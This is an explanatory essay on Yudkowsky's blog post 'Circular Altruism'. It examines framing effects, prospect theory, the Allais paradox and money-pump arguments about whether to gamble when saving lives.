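# Yudkowsky's "Circular Altruism": framing reversals and "shut up and multiply"

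## What the 2008 post argues

"Circular Altruism" is a short blog post about how to choose between ways of helping people when the outcome is uncertain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher who later founded the forum LessWrong, published it on 22 January 2008. It appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors of human judgement written mainly by him and the economist Robin Hanson. In one argument, Yudkowsky compares saving 400 people for certain with taking a 90% chance of saving 500. He holds that the gamble is right, although most people refuse it. The other argument, about torture and dust specks, gives the post its title. Both arguments end with the advice to "shut up and multiply".

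### The posts around it

Yudkowsky asked readers of *Torture vs. Dust Specks*, posted on 30 October 2007, to choose between 50 years of torture for one person and a single dust speck in the eye for each of an unimaginably large number of people. By his account, most chose the specks, and many were proud of it. In the days before "Circular Altruism", he wrote three posts about choices between gambles for money. The French economist Maurice Allais had published a set of these choices in 1953, and most people's answers do not fit any one consistent way of valuing the prizes. Yudkowsky set out the puzzle in *The Allais Paradox* (2008), answered readers who defended the usual choices in *Zut Allais!* (20 January 2008), and tried again in *Allais Malaise* (21 January 2008).

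*Zut Allais!* contains an earlier version of the rescue problem, with dollars in place of lives. Yudkowsky writes that people usually choose $400 for certain over a gamble with an 80% chance of $500 and a 20% chance of $300. But he writes that they usually choose the gamble when asked to imagine that they are $500 richer and must either lose $100 for certain or take a 20% risk of losing $200. The final sums and their probabilities are the same in both cases.

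### The rescue argument

In "Circular Altruism", Yudkowsky imagines that a disease, a monster or a war is killing people, and that there are resources for only one of two plans. He describes the plans in two ways.

| | Wording in lives saved | Wording in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | Save 400 lives, with certainty | 100 people die, with certainty |
| Option 2 | Save 500 lives, with 90% probability; save no lives, 10% probability | 90% chance no one dies; 10% chance 500 people die |
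| Majority choice, according to Yudkowsky | Option 1 | Option 2 |

The two columns match if exactly 500 people are in danger, which readers have to infer when the options are worded as lives saved. The post originally gave the wrong number of certain deaths, and Yudkowsky corrected it after a reader pointed out the error in the comments.

He compares the options by expected value, the sum of each outcome's amount times its probability. Option 2 saves an expected 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 0 = 450 lives, and option 1 saves 400. Counting deaths gives the same gap of 50, since option 2 has 0.1 × 500 = 50 expected deaths and option 1 has a certain 100.

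Expected utility is calculated the same way, but using how good each outcome is, which need not rise in proportion to the amount. For example, an even chance of $30,000 or $20,000 has the same expected value, $25,000, as an even chance of $26,000 or $24,000. But as Yudkowsky points out in *Allais Malaise*, a person to whom each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before will prefer the narrower spread. Lives saved, he writes in a parenthesis, "don't diminish in marginal utility", meaning that the five-hundredth rescue does as much good as the first. Expected utility therefore ranks the two plans the same way as expected lives do.

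As numbered premises, the argument runs:

1. The two wordings describe the same pair of options, with the same numbers of people and the same probabilities.
2. Most people nevertheless take the sure option under one wording and the gamble under the other.
3. Their feelings about certainty therefore follow the wording and do not track what matters, which is what happens to the people in danger.
4. A life saved is worth the same however many others one saves.
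5. So one should set those feelings aside and take the option with the higher expected number of lives saved: the 90% chance of 500.

Premise 2 is an empirical claim. Yudkowsky describes a preference reversal, in which people favour one option under one description and the other under an equivalent description. The claim goes back to experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, though he cites no study for it in the post.

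The post itself presents the calculation first, then uses the reversal to answer an imagined reader who protests that nobody should gamble with human lives. Yudkowsky replies that someone who read the options in terms of deaths could ask, just as angrily, how anyone could condemn 100 people to certain death when there is such a good chance of saving everyone. Because this outrage can support either plan, depending on the phrasing, it is poor evidence for either.

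Premises 1 to 3 therefore only discredit a rival to the calculation. To justify the calculation itself, Yudkowsky needs premise 4 and the unstated assumption that a 90% chance of a good result is worth nine-tenths as much as the result. He endorsed this assumption six days later in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* (2008), where he agreed that a 50% probability of something bad should weigh exactly half as much as the thing itself.

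Yudkowsky also judges this choice more harshly than he had judged the choices about money the day before. In *Allais Malaise* he insisted that neither of the usual choices is irrational taken alone. A person who needs $24,000 for a lifesaving operation does well to take a sure $24,000 over a slightly risky $27,000, and goes wrong only by then choosing differently in the companion problem. In "Circular Altruism" he calls option 1 foolish in itself. This judgment depends on premise 4, because if saving 400 people were more than nine-tenths as good as saving 500, a consistent chooser could take option 1 under both wordings.

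### The circle

The other argument depends on transitivity, the axiom that A must be better than C whenever A beats B and B beats C. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has circular preferences, which break the axiom. Whichever option they hold, they would rather have another, so no option is best. The LessWrong wiki's summary, which readers reprinted in a later rerun of *Circular Altruism*, extends the axiom to a longer series, saying that if A beats B, B beats C, and so on, then "policy A really should be better than policy Z".

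Yudkowsky returns to the torture question with a smaller but still enormous number of people, a googolplex. (A googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros; a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol zeros.) In outline:

1. Most people would rather have a googolplex people each get a dust speck in the eye than have one person suffer 50 years of torture.
2. When the alternative is a very slightly milder harm to vastly more people, the same people would rather have the slightly worse harm to fewer.
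3. A long enough series of such steps leads from the torture to the specks, so by transitivity the torture of one person is the better outcome.
4. That contradicts the preference for the specks, and the person's preferences run in a circle.
5. Circular preferences do not help anyone, so one should give up the preference for the specks.

For step 5 Yudkowsky offers a comparison. A person who drives from San Jose to San Francisco to Oakland and back to San Jose, over and over, may enjoy the drive but never gets anywhere. Preferences of this kind may feel noble, he adds, and they leave the hungry unfed. That is his whole complaint in this post, and it is about altruism: the chooser wanted to do good and does none. He does not claim here that other people could exploit an inconsistent chooser. That claim comes from *The Allais Paradox*, where he describes a money pump, charging such a person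 a penny to switch gambles and another penny to switch back. (He calls the inconsistency there "a form of preference reversal" too, but he means a choice that changes as part of the uncertainty resolves, with the wording held fixed.)

### "Shut up and multiply"

The slogan adapts "shut up and calculate", physicists' shorthand for the attitude that one should use the equations of quantum mechanics and stop asking what they mean. Many people credit the phrase to Richard Feynman. In *Could Feynman Have Said This?* (2004), the physicist N. David Mermin reported that he had searched for the source and found about a dozen web pages linking the words to Feynman, none with a reference. Mermin had used the phrase himself in a 1989 column to sum up what the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum theory meant to him, and he hypothesized that he was the first to use it in that context. He had been mocking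 the view, and in 2004 he called the phrase "snide and mindlessly dismissive". Yudkowsky, who uses the physicists' version in his essay *Quantum Non-Realism*, keeps the rude wording but means the instruction seriously.

The phrase "shut up and multiply" occurs twice in "Circular Altruism", once for each argument. After the rescue example, it means multiplying by probability, so that a 90% chance of saving 500 lives counts as saving 450. After the torture example, it means multiplying by the number of people, so that a tiny harm to a googolplex people counts a googolplex times over. This second step is aggregation, which means adding up benefits or harms to different people to judge which outcome is better. One could accept the weighting by probability and still deny that dust specks add up to a torture. Yudkowsky accepts both the weighting and the aggregation. In *The "Intuitions" Behind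 "Utilitarianism"* he writes of "multiplying by quantities and probabilities" and agrees that two separate occurrences of a harm are exactly twice as bad as one.

He wrote that follow-up because a critic, Paul Gowder, had objected that the preference for multiplying is itself an intuition, and that Yudkowsky had never argued for it. Yudkowsky concedes that all moral argument starts from intuitions, but replies that some deserve less trust than others, and that feelings about quantity have often proved unreliable. He cites findings that people would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than to protect one, and would pay the same to save 5,000 lives as 50,000. In an experiment by two Israeli psychologists, people gave far more towards treating one sick child than towards treating a group of eight, though the sum needed was the same. He thinks nobody would defend these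 responses as moral insight.

Yudkowsky argues that adding up lives follows from wanting to save more of them rather than fewer, once a person has more than one choice to make. Spending $100 on five $20 efforts that each save 5,000 people saves 25,000 in total, which is worse than spending it on a single effort that saves 50,000. This is a good argument for adding up lives across many decisions, but it bears less directly on a single rescue, and Yudkowsky himself treats the long run only as an aid to intuition. He also limits multiplying to occasions "when lives are at stake". He rejects the thesis that virtuous action always amounts to maximising expected utility, and says that with music he cares about the journey as well as the destination.

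Yudkowsky attributes many readers' resistance to the sums to "sacred values". He writes that research shows people hold some values sacred, such as human life, and others not, such as money. A proposal to trade a sacred value for an unsacred one makes them indignant, and sometimes they want to punish whoever made it. He classes refraining from torture as sacred and avoiding dust specks as unsacred, which would account for the anger at anyone who chose the torture. He also recounts, without citing a source, that a team of researchers worked out a project's cost per life saved and recommended it to a government as cost-effective. The government agency rejected the report because, it said, one cannot put a dollar value on human life, and then decided against the project.

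Explaining why people become angry does not show that they are wrong, and the post has little more on the point. The follow-up, *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, gives a fuller argument. Yudkowsky suggests there that an unconditional refusal signals that a person is trustworthy, while a rule with exceptions looks open to manipulation, so people have reason to talk as if no sum of money could ever weigh against a life. But they don't act that way, since they don't call a doctor every time they sneeze. He also argues that if sacred values had absolute priority, other values would never affect any decision, because some tiny sacred consideration would always settle it first.

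The LessWrong wiki has a more cautious version of the slogan. According to the entry *Shut Up and Multiply*, which Yudkowsky edited in April 2021 and another user edited that September, the skill is to accept an unwelcome result when one can tell that intuition, not the calculation, probably went wrong. Anyone unsure which failed should "do the math, then go with your gut" until they have more experience. Doing the math first is meant to make sure they have considered everything before deciding by judgement. Yudkowsky had already given grounds for this in another post in July 2008, where he argued that people's unspoken sense of uncertainty often does better than probabilities they put into words.

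The rescue problem passes the wiki's test fairly easily, because the probabilities are given and merely rewording the problem changes the intuition. A real rescue in which the 90% was someone's guess would be a harder case. LessWrong describes applying the slogan to torture and dust specks as "quite contentious".

### The book version

Yudkowsky later revised the post for his book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015), where it appears directly after *Zut Allais!* under the title *Feeling Moral*. The revision keeps both lists of options word for word, along with the parenthesis about marginal utility, the passage on sacred values and the slogan. It drops the step-by-step chain, the torture, the specks, the drive around San Francisco Bay and the old title. Yudkowsky still maintains that enough trivial harms, now hiccups, must outweigh any grave one, and that denying this is incoherent.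 But without the chain of comparisons meant to prove it, the claim about aggregation has less support in the book than on the blog.

Choices closer to ordinary life take their place. One is whether to spend $50 on a console game or give it to charity. Another is whether to raise $700,000 for a single bone marrow transplant or spend it on mosquito nets and save about 200 children from dying of malaria, at $3,500 per child.

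## Why the wording changes the choice: the Kahneman–Tversky experiments

Yudkowsky's rescue problem closely resembles one in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). In a classroom questionnaire, Tversky and Kahneman asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. A group of 152 read about lives saved, and a separate group of 155 read about deaths.

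| | Wording in lives saved | Wording in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Sure programme | 200 saved (72% chose this) | 400 die (22% chose this) |
| Gamble | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are (28%) | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die (78%) |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so the two columns describe the same pair of programmes. Yet support for the sure programme fell from 72% to 22%. This is a framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same options are described differently. It violates invariance, the requirement that a preference should not depend on the description.

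Each student saw only one wording, so no one gave contradictory answers. But the two groups were similar, and the difference between their answers suggests that at least half of the students would have answered differently with the other questionnaire. Kahneman and Tversky report in *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984) that the effect persists when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes, and that sophisticated respondents are as prone to it as naive ones. People who saw their conflicting answers were typically puzzled. After rereading the problems, they still wanted the sure option in one wording and the gamble in the other, but they also wanted their answers to agree. Kahneman and Tversky compare this to a perceptual illusion, though they give no figures for it.

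### Replications

The effect has held up well, although it is usually smaller than in 1981. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) gave 1,697 American adults problems about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, with many variations in wording. Among the 118 people who read the standard wordings, 23.8% of choices went to the gamble when the options described gains and 47.5% when they described losses. The wording shifted choices by 24 percentage points, but most choices went to the sure option in both cases.

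The survey dataset *Twin-2K-500* (2025) includes the original disease problem, with answers from over 2,000 people on a scale from 1 (strongly favour the sure programme) to 6 (strongly favour the gamble). The average answer was 2.85 when the outcomes were described as lives saved and 3.84 when they were described as deaths, on either side of the midpoint of 3.5. A later wave produced almost the same averages, 2.83 and 3.76.

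*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) collects the older estimates. Most are given as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within each group.

- A 2022 study with more than 100,000 participants in 49 countries found an effect of 0.61, on a closely related measure.
- A 2018 meta-analysis arrived at 0.52 after correcting for the tendency of journals to publish only positive results.
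- Many Labs, a 2014 project in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments, found 0.60.
- A 1999 meta-analysis of more than 40 studies like the disease problem found that 63% of choices went to the sure option as a gain and 41% as a loss.
- A 1998 meta-analysis covering a wider range of framing tasks found only 0.31.

Kühberger settles on about 0.60, which he illustrates as a rise from 36% to 64%.

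The reversal Yudkowsky describes, in which most people choose the sure option under one wording and the gamble under the other, is therefore common but not guaranteed. His argument requires only that many people's choices follow the wording.

His explanation, that people are responding to certainty, is less secure. *Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies* (DeKay and colleagues, 2022) reports three sets of small experiments with 2,338 people in total. When a slightly risky option replaced the certain one, the framing effect grew to as much as twice its size.

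### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky explain the reversal with prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose under risk. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, a situation they treat as neutral. "200 people will be saved" suggests a reference point where the disease kills all 600, so every survivor is a gain. "400 people will die" suggests one where nobody dies, so every death is a loss.

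In the theory, each further gain or loss also counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so the sure programme looks better than a one-third chance of saving everyone. With losses, the same effect favours the gamble, since 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600. Losses also weigh more heavily than equal gains, but that does not affect the choice here because both options in the deaths wording are losses.

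When people choose between uncertain outcomes, they give small probabilities too much weight and moderate or high ones too little, so a rise from 95% to 100% matters more to them than a rise from 30% to 35%.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated these curves in 1992 from choices about money. Kühberger gives their median formula for value as x^0.88 for a gain of x and −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x. The formula for the weight of a probability p is p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 90% chance of a gain therefore gets a weight of 0.71, and a 10% chance of a loss gets 0.17. In the table below, saving 500 people counts as 1 in the first row and losing 500 counts as 1 in the second, so the factor of 2.25 cancels.

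| | Sure option | Gamble | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (higher is better) | (400/500)^0.88 = 0.82 | 0.71 | Sure option |
| Deaths (lower is better) | (100/500)^0.88 = 0.24 | 0.17 | Gamble |

Prospect theory predicts the reversal that Yudkowsky reports, but for a different reason than in the disease problem. In the disease problem, the formula gives a one-third chance of a gain a weight of about 0.34, close to the actual probability, and the curved value function makes the sure saving attractive. In Yudkowsky's problem, the curve alone would still favor the gamble in the lives-saved wording, 0.90 to 0.82. People choose the sure saving because they give a 90% chance less weight than 0.90.

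On these figures, people would take the sure option in the lives-saved wording if it saved more than about 340 people, but in the deaths wording only if it saved more than about 433. The choice reverses because the sure option saves 400, which is between these two thresholds. Someone who multiplies would switch at 450, which is much closer to the threshold in the deaths wording. These thresholds are only a rough guide, since the curves used to calculate them were fitted to money rather than human lives.

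The psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed a serious rival to prospect theory, called fuzzy-trace theory. In their account, people reduce the numbers to a simple gist. They then prefer "some people will be saved" to "some will be saved or nobody will", but prefer "some will die or nobody will" to "some people will die".

*Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested the two theories on 1,119 people in China. With the standard wording, 44% chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as gains and 65% when they were described as losses. When the researchers deleted the part of the gamble in which nobody is saved, or nobody dies, the figures became 57% and 54%. In prospect theory, an outcome of zero adds nothing to an option's value, so the deletion should have made no difference. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts the result,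 because the deletion removes the contrast between "some" and "nobody". Either theory would suit Yudkowsky's argument, since neither describes people as weighing the lives at stake by their probabilities.

### Options with unequal expected values

Both programmes in the disease problem save an expected 200 people, so someone who multiplied would be indifferent and could choose either without error. In Yudkowsky's version, the gamble saves an expected 450 people and the certain option saves 400, so the majority he reports for the deaths wording already chooses the option with the higher expected value. By his standard, people choose wrongly only in the lives-saved wording.

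In another study, Zhou and colleagues tested options with unequal expected values. They asked 906 people to choose between a drug certain to save the health of 10 children and one with a 25% chance of saving the health of all the sick children. When 48 were sick, the gamble saved an expected 12. Half of the participants took it when they read about children saved, and 70% when they read about children harmed. When 32 were sick, the gamble saved an expected 8, and the figures were 44% and 70%. The difference in expected value had no statistically significant effect on choices.

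Expected value mattered more in the three studies from *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses*. Participants chose the gamble more often when it had the higher expected value, and they followed expected value more closely with gains than with losses.

That last finding is a reason not to trust the deaths wording in general. Tversky and Kahneman found in 1981 that most people thought a sure loss of 75 lives was worse than an 80% chance of losing 100, although the gamble has an expected loss of 80. When both probabilities were divided by ten, the same people preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. The deaths wording tends to make people choose the gamble, which happens to be the better option in Yudkowsky's example.

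The results at 25% may not carry over to Yudkowsky's 90%. The framing effect is smaller at extreme probabilities such as 1% and 99%, according to *Probabilities and the risky-choice framing effect* (2023). When Zhou and colleagues tried a 72% chance, with expected values almost equal, 57% chose the gamble when the outcomes were worded as gains and 76% when they were worded as losses. Since a majority took the gamble under both wordings, Yudkowsky's claim that most people refuse it when they read about lives saved needs to be tested at 90%.

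### Whether the descriptions are equivalent

The disease problem gives the number of people at risk, but readers of "Circular Altruism" have to infer that it is 500. If 1,000 people were in danger, saving 400 would leave 600 to die.

The figure Yudkowsky corrected seems to have been 400 certain deaths, since early commenters compared that number with the gamble. With that figure, the gamble has 350 fewer expected deaths than the sure option, so a reader could consistently have chosen the sure option in one list and the gamble in the other.

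The psychologist David Mandel objects that even when the problem states the total, people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", since some of the others might survive too, and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". The gamble is less open to this reading because its description covers both possible results. If people read the numbers this way, the sure programme is better than the gamble in one wording and worse in the other, so people who switch are being consistent. In an experiment Mandel published in 2014, the usual effect appeared among people who read the number as a minimum but not among those who read it as exact.

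The objection has less force against Yudkowsky's version. In the disease problem, the two programmes have the same expected number of survivors, so even a slight chance that some of the other 400 people survive makes the sure programme better. In Yudkowsky's version, the sure option saves 50 fewer lives on average than the gamble. A reader who takes "save 400 lives" to mean "at least 400" would have to expect half of the remaining 100 people to survive as well for the two options to be equal.

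Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson of the blog Data Colada repeated Mandel's test with the word "exactly" in the options and still found the effect. DeKay removed the ambiguity by spelling out both halves of every option, as in "200 people are saved and 400 people are not saved". The 477 people who read these full descriptions chose the gamble 25.0% of the time when the options were framed as gains and 34.9% when they were framed as losses, a gap of 10 points compared with 24 points under the standard wording. Earlier experiments of this kind had mostly found no gap, but DeKay notes that they were typically small. Incomplete descriptions probably account for much, but not all, of the framing effect.

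Kühberger offers a different defense of people who respond to wording. He draws on work by Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, who argue that a speaker's choice of words carries information. People tend to mention a quantity when it is higher than expected, so "200 people will be saved" suggests that this is a good result. A listener who draws that inference is being sensible. This is a fair point about ordinary conversation, but Yudkowsky sets out both lists and stipulates the odds, so his readers have little to infer from the wording.

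The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and argues that some framing effects are rational even in people who know that both descriptions fit the same thing. His example, as Kühberger recounts it, is Agamemnon, the king in Greek tragedy who must decide whether to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia. The killing is both obedience to the goddess Artemis and the murder of his child, and each description brings out a different reason relevant to his choice. Kühberger doubts that this argument applies to pairs such as "70% success" and "30% failure". It doesn't seem to apply to the rescue problem either, because "400 saved" and "100 dead" describe the same 500 people and give the same reasons for choosing. Bermúdez treats the disease problem as a simpler case, in which the wording merely primes a response.

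### What inconsistency can cost

A person who follows these feelings can end up worse off for certain. Kahneman and Tversky asked 150 people to make two choices about money at the same time:

- a sure gain of $240 (84% chose this), or a 25% chance to gain $1,000 (16%)
- a sure loss of $750 (13%), or a 75% chance to lose $1,000 (87%)

73% took both the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% took the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. The popular combination is worse by $10 in every outcome. When 86 people saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one. A version with smaller stakes and real money produced the same pattern.

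Someone could also exploit the reversal by redescribing the options. Suppose an official has chosen the gamble in Yudkowsky's problem, and an adviser charges a dollar for each change of plan.

1. The adviser describes the plans in lives saved. The official now prefers the sure option and pays a dollar to switch.
2. The adviser describes the same plans in deaths. The official now prefers the gamble and pays another dollar to switch back.
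3. The official has the original plan and two dollars less, and the adviser can begin again.

This is a money pump. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) mentions money pumps as a common argument for transitivity. Here the adviser needs only two options and two descriptions.

The scheme works only until the official notices that the options are the same. The official can then see that each time they switch, they are paying for a plan they will pay to abandon when the wording changes again. They may still feel the pull of each wording, but like the people who wanted their answers to agree, they have a reason to settle on one plan and stop paying. Sticking with either plan would stop the losses, so the threat of losing money gives them no reason to prefer the gamble.

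A more likely harm is that whoever words the options influences the choice. Tversky and Kahneman describe a 1982 study of lung cancer treatments in which 18% of respondents preferred radiation to surgery when they read survival rates, and 44% did when they read the same statistics as death rates. The wording affected experienced physicians as much as patients.

### Which answer to give up

If the two descriptions are equivalent, someone who strictly prefers the sure option in one wording and the gamble in the other has made at least one mistake. The reversal does not show which answer is mistaken, because choosing the sure option both times or the gamble both times would be consistent.

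One of the only two ways Kahneman and Tversky could think of to guarantee invariance is to translate every problem into a single standard form before judging it. They doubted that people could do this reliably, and for a public health policy it is unclear whether the form should count all deaths, deaths from disease or deaths from the disease in question. Even a workable standard form would not settle the choice. If one agency restated every problem as lives saved and another as deaths, each would be consistent, but on prospect theory's figures they would choose opposite plans in Yudkowsky's problem.

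The other way is to judge options by their "actuarial" consequences, which in a rescue means by expected lives. This is Yudkowsky's rule. Expected lives saved and expected deaths always add up to the number of people at risk, so the option that saves the most expected lives also has the fewest expected deaths. Kahneman and Tversky allowed that this approach "has some appeal in the context of human lives", but called it clearly inadequate for financial choices and inapplicable to outcomes that have no objective measure. Their own, more modest advice was to frame a decision in more than one way and see whether the preference stays the same.

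## Does consistency require taking the 90% chance?

A person who chooses to save 400 people for certain under both wordings passes the test that Kahneman and Tversky recommended, because redescribing the options doesn't change the choice. This person doesn't make the error found in the framing experiments. If choosing the sure option is still a mistake, the mistake must be in how the person values lives or weighs chances.

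### How quickly lives would have to lose value

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who defends expected utility theory in *On expected utility, part 2* (2022), grants that it only requires people's choices to be consistent with one another, and that people must still decide for themselves how much each outcome is worth.

If u(n) is how good it is to save n people, with u(0) = 0, then the sure option is better whenever u(400) is greater than 0.9 × u(500).

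| Value of saving n people | Sure 400 | 90% chance of 500 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| n (every life counts the same) | 400 | 450 | Gamble |
| √n | 20.0 | 20.1 | Gamble |
| n^0.4 | 10.99 | 10.81 | Sure option |
| ln(n + 1) | 5.99 | 5.59 | Sure option |

If value is the number of lives saved raised to some power, the options tie at a power of ln 0.9 / ln 0.8, or about 0.47. A square root slightly favours the gamble. For any curve, the sure option is better only if the last 100 people count, on average, less than four-ninths as much per person as the first 400.

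That is steep, but the theory allows it. In *Allais Malaise*, Yudkowsky calls a logarithmic curve the standard assumption for money, and someone who valued lives on the curve in the last row would take the sure 400 without inconsistency. His premise that lives don't have diminishing marginal utility is therefore a moral claim, which doesn't follow from any theorem about rational choice.

There is a good case for the claim that each life saved adds the same value. A woman's life is worth as much to her and her family however many strangers the same crew rescued before her. If each extra life added less value as the total number of people alive grew, 500 out of more than eight billion would be far too few to make a noticeable difference. Favouring the sure 400 therefore requires each extra life to count for less within a single rescue. But then someone has to decide whether two boats sent to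 the same flood make one rescue or two, because the people saved by the second boat count for less if both boats belong to one rescue.

The case against taking the 90% chance is clearest if the 500 are the last people alive, because humanity ends if the gamble fails. Suppose humanity's survival is worth V lives on top of the survivors' own, and that 400 people are enough for it to survive. The sure option is then worth 400 + V and the gamble 0.9 × (500 + V), so the sure option is better if V is more than 500. Anyone who cares much about future generations would put V far higher.

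This example adds a further loss that happens only if everybody dies, without making any one life count for less. The same calculation applies to a village, or to a language that would die with its last speakers. To cancel the gamble's advantage of 50 expected lives, a further loss with a 10% chance has to be as bad as 500 more deaths.

The rescuer's regret would have to meet the same standard. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a decision theory textbook, advises including everything the chooser cares about in the outcomes, such as the frustration of missing a prize that was nearly certain. That is reasonable for cash prizes, but in the rescue the frustration would have to weigh as much as 500 deaths.

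### Each person's chance of living

Suppose 500 people are at risk and nobody knows which 400 the sure option would save. Each person then has an 80% chance of living under the sure option and a 90% chance under the gamble, so all 500 have reason to prefer the gamble.

Carlsmith makes what is probably the strongest argument for Yudkowsky's answer. He imagines 1,000 people drowning and a rescuer who can either save one of them, picked at random, or take a 1% chance of saving them all. The gamble raises each person's chance of living from 0.1% to 1%, and he asks why a rescuer who refuses it would call that "helping people". The rescuer can't defend refusing as caution on their behalf, since even the most cautious person would rather have the higher chance.

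Another of his arguments shows where a critic could object. Adapted to Yudkowsky's numbers, it starts with an urn of ten balls, and the gamble saves everyone unless ball 10 is drawn.

1. Take one of the 500, Bob, and let him die on ball 1 instead of ball 10. His chance of living is still 90%, so the change seems neither better nor worse.
2. Do the same for other people until each ball means death for a different 50.
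3. The gamble has now become a certain rescue of 450 people, which is better than a certain rescue of 400.

Someone who especially dreads losing all 500 at once will object to the first step. Moving Bob's death means that ball 10 now leaves a survivor, which they consider an improvement. They can hold this view consistently, but it gives weight to the pattern of deaths in addition to what happens to each person. Each of the 500 would have a better chance of surviving if the pattern were given no weight.

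If the rescuer knows which 400 people the sure option would save, the gamble lowers their chance of living from 100% to 90% and raises the other 100 people's chance from zero to 90%. The 500 no longer agree, and in a vote the sure option would win by 400 to 100. The gamble still saves 50 more lives on average, because 100 × 0.9 − 400 × 0.1 = 50.

Carlsmith doubts that knowing the names should matter. If it did, everyone at risk should be willing to pay to stop the rescuer from learning them. Fairness also favors the gamble, because it gives all 500 the same chance of survival, while the sure option gives 100 of them none. The case for the sure option is stronger if the 400 are already safe and the gamble would endanger them, because the rescuer would then be risking some people's lives to save others.

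### The Allais choices

Under the independence axiom of textbook expected utility theory, a preference between two options stays the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. Yudkowsky's version of Allais's puzzle tests this axiom, and the last two rows below apply the same pattern to the rescue.

| Choice | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, money | $24,000 for certain | 33/34 chance of $27,000 |
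| 2, money | 34% chance of $24,000 | 33% chance of $27,000 |
| 1, lives | 400 saved for certain | 90% chance of saving 500 |
| 2, lives | 50% chance of saving 400 | 45% chance of saving 500 |

With money, most people take A in the first choice and B in the second. But the second choice is a 34% chance of facing the first. If u($0) = 0, preferring A in the first choice means u($24,000) > 33/34 × u($27,000). Multiplying both sides by 0.34 gives 0.34 × u($24,000) > 0.33 × u($27,000). Preferring B in the second choice means the opposite. No way of valuing the prizes fits both answers, so diminishing marginal utility cannot explain them.

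In the rescue, the second choice is a coin toss for the chance to face the first. Someone who takes the sure 400 must therefore also prefer a 50% chance of saving 400 to a 45% chance of saving 500. That is harder to accept, since the comfort of certainty has gone and the expected numbers are 200 and 225. It is still consistent, and a person who accepts it has nothing to fear from the money pump in *The Allais Paradox*, which works only on people who switch:

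1. A hundred-sided die will decide at noon whether the game continues, which it does on 34 or lower. At 12:05 a switch set to A or B determines which gamble the player gets.
2. Before noon the player faces the 34% and 33% chances, prefers B, and pays a penny to move the switch from A to B.
3. The die shows 12. The player now faces the sure $24,000 and the 33/34 chance, prefers A, and pays another penny to move the switch back.

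In *Zut Allais!*, Yudkowsky puts lives in place of the money, so that the player pays two lives to end up where they started.

### Choosing once, and seeing the trick coming

Many of Yudkowsky's readers replied that the choice happens only once. One reader, Gray_Area, argued that people would maximise expected value if they faced the choice a million times, but that expectations are the wrong guide for a single try. Another reader quotes this objection under *Allais Malaise*.

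Repetition makes the gamble safer. Someone who took the 90% chance in ten separate rescues would have about a 7% chance of saving fewer people than with the sure option, and in a hundred rescues the chance would be less than 0.1%. The rescues needn't be alike. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that over many independent decisions, if the stakes and probabilities aren't too extreme, maximising expected utility is likely to produce the highest total. This is a good reason for a health ministry to multiply. It is a weaker reason for someone who will face only one such choice, and no reason if the 500 are the last people alive.

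The money pump doesn't need repetition, since it takes both pennies in one game. A reader of *The Allais Paradox* gave a better reply, which was to refuse to pay the first penny. Knowing they would just pay again after noon to switch back, they would leave the switch at A and keep both pennies.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson concedes in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that people can avoid simple money pumps like this one by looking ahead, but he describes another that works because the victim looks ahead. In a version about saving lives, an official prefers saving 400 people for certain to a 90% chance of saving 500, but prefers a 45% chance of saving 500 to a 50% chance of saving 400. A coin toss will decide whether any rescue can go ahead, and the official currently plans to take the 90% chance of saving 500 if it can.

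1. Before the toss, an adviser offers to leave the plan alone for a dollar. If the official refuses and the coin allows a rescue, the adviser will offer a free switch to the sure 400.
2. The official foresees accepting the free switch, so refusing now amounts to a 50% chance of saving 400.
3. The official prefers a 45% chance of saving 500, even at the cost of a dollar, and pays.

The official could have kept the same plan for nothing by turning down both offers. They paid for protection from their own later choice.

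The official might instead resolve to refuse both offers. Gustafsson answers that when the free switch comes, the official will still prefer the sure 400, so refusing it will mean acting against their own preference. If the resolution changes that preference, the official has abandoned the pattern of preferences that made the money pump possible, which Gustafsson counts as a victory for money-pump arguments.

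One objection is that nobody will ever meet such an adviser. Yudkowsky replies that being rational shouldn't depend on luck, and that preferences that would force a pointless loss in some possible situation are faulty in every situation. He is using the pump to test whether preferences are consistent, which is fair if one accepts his assumption that only what can still happen should bear on a choice. The test doesn't show that anyone loses anything in an ordinary rescue.

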